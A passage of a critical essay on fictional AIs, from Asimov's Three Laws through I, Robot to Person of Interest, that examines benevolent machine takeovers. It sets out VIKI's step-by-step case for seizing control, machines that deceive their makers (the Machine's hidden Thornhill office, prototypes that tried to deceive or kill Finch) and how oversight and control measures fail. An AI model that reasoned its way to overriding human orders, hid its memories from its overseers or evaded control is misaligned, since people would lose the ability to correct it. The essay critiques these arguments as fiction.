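2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
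3. It must protect its own existence, unless that would break either of the other two.

Suppose a man orders his robot to wait on a river bank, and the water would ruin it. A child falls in. Under the Third Law the robot should stay dry, and under the Second it should stay where it is, but the First Law outranks both, so it goes in to save the child. If the man's hat falls in instead and he orders the robot to fetch it, nobody is in danger, so the First Law doesn't apply. The Second Law outranks the Third, so the robot obeys and is ruined. If he gives no new order, the robot stays on the bank and the hat floats away.

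In "Runaround" the Laws work less neatly. Two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. There is danger near the pool, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong urge to survive balance exactly, so Speedy keeps circling the pool. The engineers will die without the selenium, but Speedy doesn't know that. One of them finally walks out into the deadly heat where Speedy can see him, and the First Law makes it come to his rescue.

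The First Law forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Because it outranks the Second Law, which requires obedience, a robot's owner can't order it to abandon a rescue. Few people would object to this when a child is drowning. But the Law doesn't specify how small a risk counts as harm, and a robot that counted every risk would have to overrule people constantly.

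Asimov saw this problem early. In "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), robots at a research station keep dragging scientists away from radiation that is harmless for short periods, so the management orders some robots without the clause about inaction. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is appalled, because one of these robots could drop a heavy weight on a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

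### The free trial

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared four months later in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), which Campbell edited. Its protagonist, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. He finds a new shop staffed by humanoids, small black robots that share a single brain on the distant planet Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and they offer every household a free trial.

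The humanoids take over Two Rivers mostly through paperwork. They ask Underhill to sign his property over to them in exchange for their service. They deposit so much money at the local bank that it refuses him another loan. One of his salesmen resigns because his own humanoid says he needn't work any more, and the trucking company that delivers Underhill's stock has already signed itself over to the humanoids. When Underhill drives through a red light on his way home, the humanoid that stops him says that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that once people are "completely supervised", they won't need police.

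The humanoids start with driving and, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, end by forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented them. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years, and he tries to destroy their central brain but fails. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the humanoids operate on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, removing both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Sledge has the operation and wakes up contented. Underhill quickly says he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

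Troynovant observes that Asimov's Laws and Williamson's directive are basically the same rules. The Prime Directive doesn't rank its three duties, but the humanoids always put guarding people above obeying them, as Asimov's Laws require. The humanoids look after each person separately, without needing a grand theory about humanity, and can injure someone only "to prevent greater injury to another". A strict enough reading of the First Law would produce Two Rivers. Asimov's household robots avoid this mainly because he gave them a sensible idea of what harm is, which the Law doesn't contain.

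Williamson wrote the story soon after the atomic bombings of Japan, when he was worried that well-intentioned inventions could turn out disastrously. The sequel is more hopeful. Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson* dates it to 1948 in magazine form and 1949 as a book.

### From a human being to humanity

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) changes the other important word in the First Law. By 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors in their work that have harmed several people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the Society.

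Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they are moving their opponents out of positions where they could do harm. They keep this secret because people would be angry and resist. She says they have generalized the First Law to forbid a machine from harming humanity or letting humanity come to harm.

The original Law protects "a human being", so a robot can't hurt one person merely because many others would benefit. Under the new version, the Machines can put a man out of work without breaking the Law, because humanity as a whole can be better off even when some of its members are worse off.

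Byerley is horrified that people have lost control of their future. Calvin replies that they never had it. Scarce resources and economic forces they didn't understand have always shaped their future, and now the Machines understand those forces and can prevent the wars they used to cause. The story's title means that conflict has become avoidable, though EBSCO's guide to Asimov's stories notes that the Machines have meanwhile made themselves indispensable. Asimov gives Calvin the stronger argument and clearly agrees with her. In a thesis on Asimov's robots, Googe (2017) writes that Asimov continued to believe throughout the Second World War that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict.

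The Machines arrange for their critics to lose their jobs. Calvin is right that nobody chose the famines and slumps of the past, but those didn't fall especially on the people trying to end them. Byerley's plan to suppress the Society would at least have been public, and people could have argued about it.

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots, Daneel and Giskard, turn Calvin's generalization into a formal rule, the Zeroth Law, under which a robot may not harm humanity or let it come to harm. According to IMDb's notes on the *I, Robot* film, Asimov made the other three Laws subject to the Zeroth Law. Giskard, which can read and adjust minds, then discovers a plot to slowly make the Earth radioactive. It lets the process go ahead because people forced to leave a dying planet will settle the galaxy. But it can't be certain that this will benefit humanity, and the doubt destroys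 its brain.

Giskard's breakdown is where these stories are most honest about how hard the Zeroth Law is to apply. A robot can see that a child is drowning but can't foresee how humanity will be doing in a thousand years. Giskard's doubt doesn't help the people on Earth, where the radioactivity keeps rising.

### VIKI's argument

The film *I, Robot* takes little from the book except its title, the Laws and some names. According to the *I, Robot* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the studio rewrote an unrelated script about a robot murder to include them, then hired Akiva Goldsman to add action. The entry describes the result as moderately appealing, with Asimov's "pacifism and optimism replaced with cynicism and violence". Still, the film contains the clearest statement of the argument for a benevolent takeover.

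In Chicago in 2035, the robot designer Alfred Lanning falls to his death at the offices of U.S. Robotics. Detective Del Spooner (Will Smith) suspects Sonny, a robot he finds hiding in Lanning's laboratory. The company is about to put its new model, the NS-5, into homes all over the country, and each NS-5 has a permanent link to the company's central computer, VIKI. One evening the NS-5s order everyone indoors and attack those who resist. VIKI tells Spooner and Susan Calvin that its understanding of the Laws has evolved. Its reasoning runs as follows:

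1. Robots must not let people come to harm through inaction.
2. This duty covers humanity as a whole.
3. Left to themselves, people will go on fighting wars and poisoning the Earth until they destroy themselves.
4. Robots can prevent this only by taking control.
5. The lives and freedoms lost in taking control are a smaller harm than the one it prevents.

So the robots must take over. Orders to stop make no difference, because obedience ranks below preventing harm.

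The first premise is part of the First Law. The second isn't, and Theme Ontology's *I, Robot* rightly describes VIKI as misinterpreting the Laws in a way that no human would have intended. But the Laws made the mistake easy. Asimov ranked the three Laws against each other without ranking the two halves of the First Law. When a robot can save some people only by injuring others, the First Law forbids both acting and doing nothing. VIKI needs its second premise to resolve this conflict. If the Law protects humanity as a whole, then, as VIKI says, "some humans must be sacrificed", and killing a protester no longer breaks the Law.

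The third premise is a prediction. The wars and pollution are real, but people have survived many wars, and the film's Chicago looks prosperous and in no immediate danger.

VIKI's fourth premise is the weakest. VIKI never tries anything short of force. It could at least have published a warning, since it works for a company that is putting a robot in every home. Asimov's Machines prevented war worldwide and ended only a few careers. VIKI's takeover begins with a battle in the streets, so VIKI causes some of the violence it means to prevent.

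In the fifth premise, VIKI admits that people will lose freedoms, but it assumes that it may give up those freedoms on their behalf. It compares people to children who need saving from themselves, but its plan includes no point at which it would give up its authority, as parents do when their children grow up.

VIKI's argument therefore fails even for someone who accepts the Zeroth Law, because VIKI hasn't shown that force was necessary. That is reason enough to condemn what happens in Chicago, but the objection wouldn't apply if people really were about to destroy themselves and nothing gentler could stop them. For that case, the film relies on Sonny.

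### Sonny's answer

Lanning gave Sonny emotions and a second processing system, so Sonny can choose whether to obey the Laws. When VIKI asks whether Sonny sees the logic of the plan, Sonny says yes, but adds that the plan "just seems too heartless", and helps Spooner and Calvin destroy VIKI.

Sonny's objection that the plan is heartless doesn't show which of VIKI's five steps is wrong, but it is reasonable to reject a conclusion if you are surer that it is wrong than that all the premises are right. One of VIKI's premises is a prediction about the fate of the entire species, which deserves a good deal of doubt. Sonny's horror at the plan gives it a reason to distrust the reasoning. VIKI has no such check, because it believes that whatever follows from the Laws must be right.

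The film also makes its argument through two rescues. Spooner hates robots because one pulled him out of a sinking car and left a girl to drown in another, having calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and she had 11 per cent. Spooner says that 11 per cent was more than enough, and that a human being would have known it. Near the end, Sonny is carrying the only weapon that can destroy VIKI when Calvin is about to fall to her death. A robot that acted only on probabilities would let her fall and deal with VIKI first. Spooner shouts to Sonny to save her, so Sonny throws him the weapon and catches her, and Spooner destroys VIKI.

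This works out a little too conveniently, because if Spooner had missed the throw, Sonny would have saved one woman and left everybody else under VIKI's control. The robot at the car crash also deserves more sympathy than Spooner gives it. His complaint is easier to accept as grief than as advice for rescuers. If those odds were typical, always going for the less likely survivor would save about one person for every four saved under the robot's rule.

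Sonny does meet the definition of conscience used for M-5. Joining VIKI was the safer choice, because U.S. Robotics had condemned Sonny to destruction and VIKI was about to put robots in charge. Sonny instead sided with people who had been trying to destroy it, because it thought VIKI's actions were wrong.

But Sonny also killed Lanning. VIKI was watching Lanning so closely that he couldn't warn anyone, so he made Sonny promise to do one thing for him, and then told it to kill him, knowing that his death would bring Spooner to the building. The First Law would have stopped an ordinary robot, but Sonny was free to keep this terrible promise, just as it is free to reject VIKI's plan. Theme Ontology notes that the killing weighs on Sonny's conscience afterwards.

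The film contains some admirable rule-followers, though it is often taken to favour conscience over rules. When the NS-5s attack Spooner where the company stores its older robots, the older robots rush to defend him, and the NS-5s tear them apart. The older robots have the same three Laws as VIKI, and when they see a human in danger they protect him, as the First Law requires.

The Three Laws work until VIKI reinterprets them and imposes its interpretation on every robot linked to it. Sonny calls the other NS-5s "slaves to logic", but the logic they follow is VIKI's, and they can't check it. Lanning's best precaution was to build Sonny so that VIKI couldn't overrule him. Sonny didn't need to be wiser than the other robots, as long as he could disagree with VIKI.

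### A rescue nobody could refuse

Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In it, a programmer named Lawrence builds a series of talking computers. An early one, Intellect 39, has only a television camera for a face, but has learned to suggest human expressions with its focus mechanism and a red light. Its successor, Prime Intellect, follows the Three Laws. While studying a quirk of quantum physics in its own processors, it discovers how to move and change matter anywhere.

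Prime Intellect takes over by following the First Law as Lawrence wrote it, without reinterpreting it. The law forbids it to let a human being come to harm through inaction. A machine with limited reach can obey by helping whoever is nearby, but once Prime Intellect can reach everyone, it is allowing every death that it doesn't prevent, and the same law requires a takeover. So it abolishes death and remakes the world as a kind of simulation in which it can keep everybody safe.

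Caroline, an old woman dying of cancer, is one of the first people Prime Intellect saves, though she hadn't wanted to be saved. She spends much of her endless new life getting killed for sport, as painfully as she can arrange, and Prime Intellect restores her every time. TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* page opens by describing a future with no war, famine, sickness or fear, "and nothing to do".

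Underhill also had nothing to do, but that was because the humanoids can't undo accidents and so forbid almost everything. Prime Intellect can undo anything, so it lets people do almost whatever they like. In most respects they are freer than anyone has ever been, but they can no longer do anything that can't be undone. Caroline finds that nothing she does matters much, because none of it can go permanently wrong.

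She is persuasive but hardly typical. A young father with the same cancer might have thought Prime Intellect the best thing that had ever happened. Her strongest complaint is that she had no say in the matter, and the Three Laws can't resolve it because they contain nothing about consent. People can give orders under the Second Law, but an order to let somebody die conflicts with the First, so a dying woman's refusal has no effect. Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, blames the disaster on Lawrence's ignorance of later research into goal systems that might have prevented what he calls a "Second Law lock-out". The term fits any machine that has stopped obeying orders in order to prevent harm.

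### In defence of Multivac

Asimov returned to the question in *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), which the *New York Times* commissioned as its first piece of fiction. The introduction proposes moving the argument about man and machine several centuries ahead, where it will be "stark and simple". In the story, catastrophes have killed nearly everyone. Computers saved the five million survivors and merged into one, Multivac, which now governs them through millions of robots.

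Multivac's rule is mild. People choose their own work, though they need permission for it and for having children. They can say what they like, because Multivac acts only on what they do. When Simon Hines attacks one of its outlets, he loses his work permits for two years, and human judges would have treated him "more quickly and less fairly". Ronald Bakst, who has given evidence against Hines, defends the system to Noreen, the woman he has been living with. He asks whether she has forgotten the twentieth century, and says people now live long, secure and happy lives. "We live worthlessly now," she answers, in the version that Creative Computing (1976) reprinted. She thinks any more of Multivac's help will "soften us to death", and belongs to a powerless group of fourteen dissidents who call themselves the Congress.

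Bakst's case deserves a better reply than Noreen gives. She wants to keep the robots, farms and factories and run them without Multivac. When he asks how well people would do it, she can only say "Well enough", though most people died the last time humans ran the world. A person in a famine or a war isn't very free either, as Susan Calvin might have pointed out, and many human governments have offered less freedom than Multivac and none of its comfort. Colossus also promised peace, but it kept killing people to get it.

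Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* makes the objection from freedom in its title. He wrote it for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave "With Folded Hands" an award in 2018. Noreen's version of the objection depends on people going soft, which might not happen. A better version starts from how the benevolent machines treat people who disagree with them. The humanoids cut the discontent out of dissenters' brains. Bakst brings Multivac a problem about breeding a more contented humanity, and Multivac becomes absorbed in it, since by its own ethics nothing could make people happier than accepting Multivac. A ruler that judges itself by how contented people are can always improve its results by altering the people. Their happiness then no longer shows that it rules well, and nobody is left to tell it if it doesn't.

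Most of this objection would not apply to a benevolent machine that people could dismiss. They might keep it for centuries, and be right to do so. But Multivac punishes even a blow against one of its outlets, and the Machines remove their critics before anyone can vote on whether to keep the Machines.

Fandom's *The Life and Times of Multivac* explains that Bakst has long been secretly plotting against Multivac, and that he betrayed Hines to win the computer's trust. He has also proved mathematically that any network like Multivac has at least one point where a single break will bring down the rest. While Multivac is distracted by the breeding problem, he walks up to that point in Denver and pulls a joint apart. The computer's hum stops for good. He tells the fourteen members of the Congress, who are watching by video link, that he has given them their freedom. They stare at him silently,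 and he asks, "Isn't that what you want?" He had not asked them, or any of the other five million people who depended on the machine, before he acted.

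## Person of Interest and the machine taught right from wrong

Harold Finch, the programmer at the centre of the television series *Person of Interest*, teaches his computer that people matter, whereas nobody in Asimov's story tries to teach Multivac anything. Finch still doesn't trust his computer. Jonathan Nolan created the series and ran it with Greg Plageman. CBS broadcast its 103 episodes between September 2011 and June 2016.

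After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finch (Michael Emerson) builds the American government a supercomputer called the Machine, which monitors the country's cameras, calls and emails to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government classes as "irrelevant" and ignores. At first Finch ignores them too, over the objections of his business partner, Nathan Ingram. After Ingram's death, Finch hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer, to prevent the murders.

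### Three limits

The Machine gives its users a social security number and nothing else. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, an October 2013 interview, Nolan said he had wondered how anyone could build such a system conscientiously, since its owners might use it to get rid of political rivals or to sort Americans by their opinions. He thought the simplest precaution was a black box that takes in everything and gives out only the answer, so that a president can't use it to get a list of his critics.

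Nobody can check the Machine's reasons, so Reese has to find out for himself whether each person is the victim or the killer. Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi), a government agent, kills people that a source she knows as "Research" has identified as terrorists. When her partner starts asking where the information comes from, her employers try to kill her.

The second limit is on memory. Finch programs the Machine to delete its memories at the end of every day because he is afraid of what it might grow into. He later looks into a man called Thornhill and discovers that he doesn't exist. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, an essay by the critic Abigail Nussbaum, recounts that the Machine invented Thornhill and his company, whose staff retype the memories it prints out. Finch had meant to keep the Machine simple and safe, but he gave it a strong reason to deceive him, since it could keep a memory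 only by hiding it. The deletion also worked against his teaching, because a learner needs to remember how its earlier choices turned out. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* quotes Nolan's view that Finch had made a living thing and then "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing."

Finch also seals the Machine so that nobody, including him, can give it orders. This protects the public from whoever is in office, but it leaves the government with a very expensive system that it can't query, which creates demand for a machine without safeguards. John Greer, a former British spy who runs a private intelligence company called Decima, tells a senator that the Machine "spoke but never listened" and offers him a rival system that "not only listens but obeys".

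Late in the third season of *Person of Interest*, Finch tells Greer why he limited the Machine. It had developed unexpected abilities at an exponential rate, and he feared that by the time he understood them it would be too late to stop it. It might even decide that humanity was irrelevant. His fear is reasonable, but the limits address it rather poorly. The number and the seal restrain the Machine's users more than the Machine, and it got around the deletion by hiring typists.

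### After Snowden

In June 2013, between the second and third seasons, the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the National Security Agency's data collection, including a program called PRISM. Plageman joked in TIME's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest* that the producers were printing T-shirts that said "Toldja". Nolan wasn't surprised either, because he had based the Machine partly on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that Congress had stopped a decade earlier over privacy concerns, and he believed that the work had moved somewhere more secret.

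Snowden's disclosures changed what critics said about the series more than how many people watched it. The A.V. Club's *How Person Of Interest captures the national post-post-9/11 mood* says the series was no longer fashionable by the middle of its first season, though it kept its ratings. After the leaks, journalists interviewed its producers as experts on surveillance. But the average audience fell from about 16 million in the season that ended just before the leaks to about 14 million in the next, after CBS moved the series to a later slot on a different night. The interviewer in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) calls the effect of Snowden a "blip of interest".

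Some commentators thought that the series excused the surveillance it depicted. Nolan called this ridiculous and said the show was a way of "posing questions, not supplying answers". But he conceded to Smithsonian magazine that the series takes for granted that the Machine exists and that such a thing could do good in the right hands.

Mass surveillance works in the series, and critics have a fair objection to this that Nolan doesn't answer. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest is making political science fiction* calls it a fantasy, since the real NSA program seems to have been much less effective. PopMatters adds that the writers never question whether the country needed the Machine, because they imagine an America that would have suffered repeated attacks without it. Since the spying in the story always finds a real killer, we can't learn much from it about whether to put up with spying that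 often finds nobody. The series is better suited to exploring what a machine should do with what it learns.

Academic writers have mostly studied the series as a product of the fears that followed 2001. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016), in *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, interpret it using the sociologist Frank Furedi's work on how societies become afraid. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* argues that the series makes a fetish of data mining, which its heroes use to find people to rescue, while its picture of inescapable surveillance is "anything but sanguine". Both can be true, since viewers may enjoy watching the heroes use a power they would hate to live under. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, a researcher at the civil liberties group called the series "the best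 possible kind of homework", but was glad to see the end of its "silly" privacy terrorists.

After real events caught up with the surveillance plot, Nolan said he would push further into science fiction, as he had always intended. Early on, someone asked whether the series needed to explain where the numbers came from, or mention a machine at all. According to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, Plageman insisted that viewers had to understand that "this is about A.I."

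### Forty-odd failures and a game of chess

Flashbacks in the fourth-season episode "Prophets" show that Finch made some forty versions of the Machine before the one the government received, and that each tried to deceive or kill him within hours of starting up. In one scene he hammers at a motherboard while the room burns around him.

Finch destroyed them all. That was sensible, but a programmer who deletes every version he catches lying will end up with either an honest one or one whose lies he can't detect. He can't easily tell which he has, and the Thornhill office shows that the Machine could fool him for a long time. The best evidence that he got an honest one, or at least a kind one, is what it did with its freedom years later.

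His remedy was to teach the Machine to care about the people it watched. Root (Amy Acker), a hacker and killer who worships the Machine and despises nearly everyone else, considers this a mutilation. She asks Finch how badly he had to "break it to make it care about people". He replies that teaching it to care is "what made it work", because the Machine couldn't begin to help people until it knew that they mattered. Root is right that he has treated it harshly, and some of her complaints are hard to answer. He "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and handed it to corrupt officials. He also wiped its memory, which set a poor example of the compassion he was trying to teach.

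"If-Then-Else", broadcast on 6 January 2015, shows the most important lesson. By then a rival supercomputer called Samaritan is at large. It has crashed the New York stock market, and its agents have trapped Finch, Reese, Root and their colleague Lionel Fusco, a detective, in the exchange. On a subway train, Shaw is trying to get the exchange's security codes from a passenger when a suicidal man reveals that he is wearing a bomb. The Machine has a moment to find a plan, and the episode plays out its simulations:

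1. Finch and Root go to the security room while Reese and Fusco take the lift controls. Samaritan's agents overpower both pairs, and Finch dies.
2. The pairs swap places. Reese, wounded, sets off a grenade that kills him and everyone else in the room. Root dies too.
3. All four take the security room together without killing anybody and rescue the market. They have a 2.07 per cent chance of surviving the last stage, the fight to reach a lift.

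Shaw shoots the bomber in the failed simulations and talks him out of setting off the bomb in the third. The Machine, nearly out of time, tells its people to try the third plan. Shaw then arrives with explosives, which raises the odds to 22.48 per cent. When the lift jams, she steps out to press an override button under fire, and the doors close as one of Samaritan's agents shoots her.

Between the simulations, Finch teaches the Machine chess in a park in 2003. Once it wins regularly, he tells it that he doesn't enjoy the game because it comes from a brutal age when people believed in kings and pawns. "Real people aren't pieces," he says, and anyone who sees the world as a chessboard "deserves to lose".

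WOPR also learned from a board game, but only that some games have no winner, and it then offered to play chess. Finch's objection would apply even to a war that the Machine was certain to win. He also gives a reason, which John Connor could not do when he forbade the T-800 to kill.

The lesson is that nobody is worth more than anybody else, and that people "are not a thing that you can sacrifice". These two ideas can conflict. If everyone counts equally, five deaths are worse than one, so a machine that believed only the first idea might kill one person to save five. The ban on sacrifice would stop it. In the stock exchange the ideas hardly conflict, since Shaw gives herself up and nobody else makes that choice for her. PopMatters suggests that the Machine needs the lesson because of the way it thinks. It sees its friends die in simulation after simulation, which could easily make any single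 life seem unimportant.

### The congressman

The series had already combined the two ideas nine months earlier, in "Death Benefit", broadcast on 15 April 2014. The Machine sends Finch the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman. Reese joins McCourt's bodyguards under a false name, gets into a gunfight with men from Decima and drives off with him. Finch then searches a captured Decima man's phone and learns that the man's orders were to protect the congressman. McCourt admits that he has been taking share tips from Decima in return for getting Samaritan through Congress.

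The only people who threaten McCourt are therefore the ones who have just rescued him. Reese concludes that the Machine wants them to kill him.

Finch first tries to change McCourt's mind. He warns of a catastrophe, asks how much money it would take and, according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*, threatens to report McCourt's share dealing to the financial regulator. McCourt refuses, saying that people want protection and "they just don't want to know how".

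Reese argues for killing McCourt because it would sacrifice one life to save many. He points out that he and Shaw did this for years when the Machine identified a terrorist. He adds that doing nothing has consequences too, and mentions the murder of their friend Joss Carter. Shaw's argument is that they should trust the Machine now. Six months ago she would have shot McCourt already, but she has got used to saving people, and they have managed that only by trusting it.

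Finch replies that McCourt is a corrupt pawn, not a terrorist, and that they "are not assassins". He says he will quit if the Machine is now asking for murder. Doux Reviews' *We’re entering uncharted territory* (2014) expresses similar dismay. Its reviewer had come to trust the Machine profoundly and now saw it order a death because a man's non-violent acts might endanger others.

Shaw's argument is weaker than it sounds. The Machine has an excellent record, but the team could investigate every earlier number and confirm the danger before acting. This time they have only the Machine's forecast that McCourt's vote might get people killed. The Person of Interest Wiki compares the choice to the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train from five people to one, but that bystander knows the switch will work. Killing McCourt would stop Samaritan only if Greer couldn't buy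 another politician. Finch also hadn't yet carried out his threat to expose McCourt.

The forecast turns out to be right, so the matter isn't quite settled in Finch's favour. Reese spares McCourt, who promptly phones Senator Ross Garrison to promise him the legislation. Garrison then lets Greer test Samaritan for 24 hours on the NSA's New York data, supposedly to find a terrorist. Greer uses the time to look for Finch. Many people who die in the next two seasons might have lived if Reese had fired.

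So Finch can't rest his case on doubt alone. He has to say that killing McCourt would have been wrong even if it had worked, and he can use the chess lesson to explain why. He could also argue that the team would have become people who kill whoever a secret machine names, without knowing why. That was Shaw's old job, and Greer's agents do the same for Samaritan. This seems to me the better argument, because it doesn't depend on guessing how the vote would go.

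It is harder to explain why the Machine would ask for a sacrifice at all, eleven years after the chess lesson. Perhaps it had decided that this once the number of lives at stake mattered more. But nobody in the house hears it ask. Reese infers the request from a bare number, and the Machine also sends a number when it wants the team to *prevent* a killing. It might have sent this one because it foresaw that they would be tempted to kill the man. The characters never take this possibility seriously, and the Machine, which by then could talk through Root, doesn't explain. Because of Finch's first precaution, the Machine names people without giving reasons, and his team has to decide on that basis whether a man should die.

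Later episodes leave the argument unresolved. They show the harm that came from sparing McCourt, but they also give Finch the best speech in the series when they return to the Machine's education.

### Samaritan's quiet takeover

Samaritan began as a rival NSA project under Arthur Claypool, an old classmate of Finch's. Congress cancelled it when the Machine was ready first. It lacks Finch's precautions, so its operators can see everything it gathers and direct it at any target.

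Greer promises Senator Garrison that Samaritan will obey, and Garrison believes him, but Greer tells Finch that he has no intention of controlling it. Greer grew up in England during the Blitz and spent the Cold War in MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Nolan told Gizmodo that these experiences left Greer believing that "humans make terrible rulers". After activists expose the Machine's program and the government shuts it down, officials want a replacement so badly that they don't examine Samaritan closely. One of them, known only as Control, nominally runs Samaritan for the government and gradually realises that she is a figurehead.

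Samaritan recruits people who want what it offers. It uses an online treasure hunt to find Claire Mahoney, a student who lost her parents in a senseless accident. Finch warns her who is behind the game, but she isn't bothered, because she is desperate for order. Samaritan also hires a former convict and a former United Nations investigator, and it speaks through a small boy.

In the fourth season, Samaritan puts surveillance software on schoolchildren's computers. It buys and sells newspapers to get rid of awkward journalists, which recalls how Asimov's Machines dealt with their critics. It replaces the government of a small town to hide a factory that makes brain implants for its agents. It sometimes acts less discreetly to impress the authorities, such as by crashing the stock market or stopping crime for a day. Most people go on with their lives and are perhaps a little happier.

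Nolan and Plageman loved *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, and they told Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is* that the film's arms race gave them the idea of a second machine. They also used the voice of Colossus in a scene set in a lift. Colossus had to announce itself because it ruled by threat, but the takeover in their own series works because nobody knows about it. In Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, Nolan says he likes to play a game of asking "What if it already happened?" He argues that people once saw the hand of a god in bad weather and have rightly learned not to, so if a machine quietly interfered with markets and politics, they would put it down to chance and dismiss anyone who said otherwise as a conspiracy theorist.

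This is plausible for a while. A real Samaritan would need many people to keep quiet, including reporters who had lost their jobs and a whole town council. But it wouldn't need to fool everyone, as long as those who noticed couldn't persuade the rest.

Plageman told Gizmodo that nobody knew whether an artificial intelligence would have morals, so the writers made two, one moral and one that might not be. The systems meet once, through human spokesmen, and disagree about whether people do better with free will or with firm guidance. Claire later argues to Finch that Samaritan could arrange human affairs for the greatest benefit, with a little collateral damage. The Machine accepts that people will manage their lives badly and tries to keep them alive.

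The contrast between the Machine and Samaritan is less sharp than the writers sometimes suggest. The Machine also spies on everyone, and no voter approved it. It arranged for Finch to meet Grace, the woman he loved, without telling either of them. When Root's contempt for people becomes a problem, the Machine has her confined to a mental hospital while the two of them argue about what she calls "methodology". But it lets her argue, and she comes out a better person, still free to dislike her orders. Samaritan's implants leave its agents less freedom to disagree.

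Finch built the Machine to save lives, so its rescues in the first two seasons are little evidence that it has a conscience. At the end of the second season it gets free of his controls and moves itself to a place that nobody knows. It goes on saving strangers, although Root would gladly have helped it do anything it liked. In the fourth season this becomes dangerous, because the team is hiding from Samaritan under false identities and each rescue could expose the few people the Machine relies on. A machine that cared only about surviving or winning would stop sending numbers until the war was over. The Machine keeps sending them against its own interest, though nobody can compel it to, and this is as good an example of conscience as any in these stories.

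The AI researcher Steve Omohundro recorded a discussion with the producers of the series. In his note on it, *Person of Interest DVD* (Omohundro, 2014), he praised the series' treatment of the ethics of privacy, security and AI. The post *Person of Interest*, on the science fiction novelist Peter Watts's blog, lists the stock characters, including the villain with the British accent, and asks how such a formulaic programme became "so bloody fascinating".

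### The last season

By the end of the fourth season, Samaritan has driven the Machine from its hiding place in the national power grid and cornered it in a Brooklyn substation. Finch saves a compressed core of the Machine on memory cards in a briefcase, which he cools with bags of ice (TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections, The 'Terrifying Dystopia'* (2015)).

Finch now has to ask whether the limits he put on the Machine were a mistake. He imposed them so that it could never become a tyrant, and another machine without them has become one. He makes small copies of the two systems fight in a sealed laptop, hoping the Machine will learn how to win. Root tells him he built it but refuses to accept what he created. She then dies from a bullet meant for him, and the Machine, which has never had a voice of its own, starts speaking in hers. In TV Insider's *‘Person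 of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution*, Plageman said that if the Machine was going to choose anyone's voice, it would choose Root's.

Finch steals a computer virus called Ice-9 rather than unleash the Machine. The virus can destroy Samaritan but will also destroy the Machine and much of the world's computing. Greer sacrifices himself in a failed attempt to kill Finch. While Finch hesitates, the Machine shows him how his friends' lives would have gone without it, and he then releases the virus.

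In "Death Benefit" Finch would not kill one corrupt man to stop Samaritan. Now he gives up a mind that he has slowly come to regard as alive, and he must know that people depend on the computers he is about to wreck. He could say that he isn't aiming at anyone's death, and many philosophers think it is worse to kill someone as a means than to cause a death as a side effect. But the people harmed might not find that distinction comforting, and Reese could fairly have asked why it took two years and Root's death to change Finch's mind about acting.

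One copy of Samaritan survives the virus, and Reese dies making sure it is destroyed. Nolan said in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets, Including Cut 'Reunion' Scene* (2016) that Reese "always had a bullet with his name on it". PopMatters finds the ending too neat because it brings the technology back under control, which the series had spent years showing nobody could do. The last scene partly answers this complaint by showing that a copy of the Machine, with the same powers and purpose as before, has survived on a satellite, much as P-1 survived the soldiers who thought they had destroyed it.

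Finch is in Paris by then, reunited with Grace. He had warned the Machine in the park in 2003 that one day he would be gone and it would have no one to talk to. The Machine's new copy calls a pay phone in New York as Shaw walks past, and she answers.

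## How the machines gain power, and how some acquire a conscience

Of these ten computers, only the Machine ends its story both outside anyone's control and still in touch with friends. The table shows what each computer's builders wanted, what the computer came to want, and how people lost control of it.

| Machine | Given purpose | What it comes to want | Route to power | Why control failed | What stops it |
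|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Guard the peace with America's missiles | To govern people so that they can't fight | Its government gives it the missiles, then a link to Guardian | Its makers built it so that nobody could interfere | Nothing in the film, though it is out of action by the third novel |
| Proteus IV | Answer its owners' questions | A child that will carry its mind | A forgotten terminal in its maker's house | Harris thought the terminal was off, and his switch ended only the conversation | ICON or Proteus itself shuts it down, but the child lives |
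| P-1 | Acquire storage and stay hidden | To go on living, and Burgess's company | Breaks into computers by telephone | It falsified the reports that would have exposed it | Soldiers corner it and it sets off explosives, but some of it survives |
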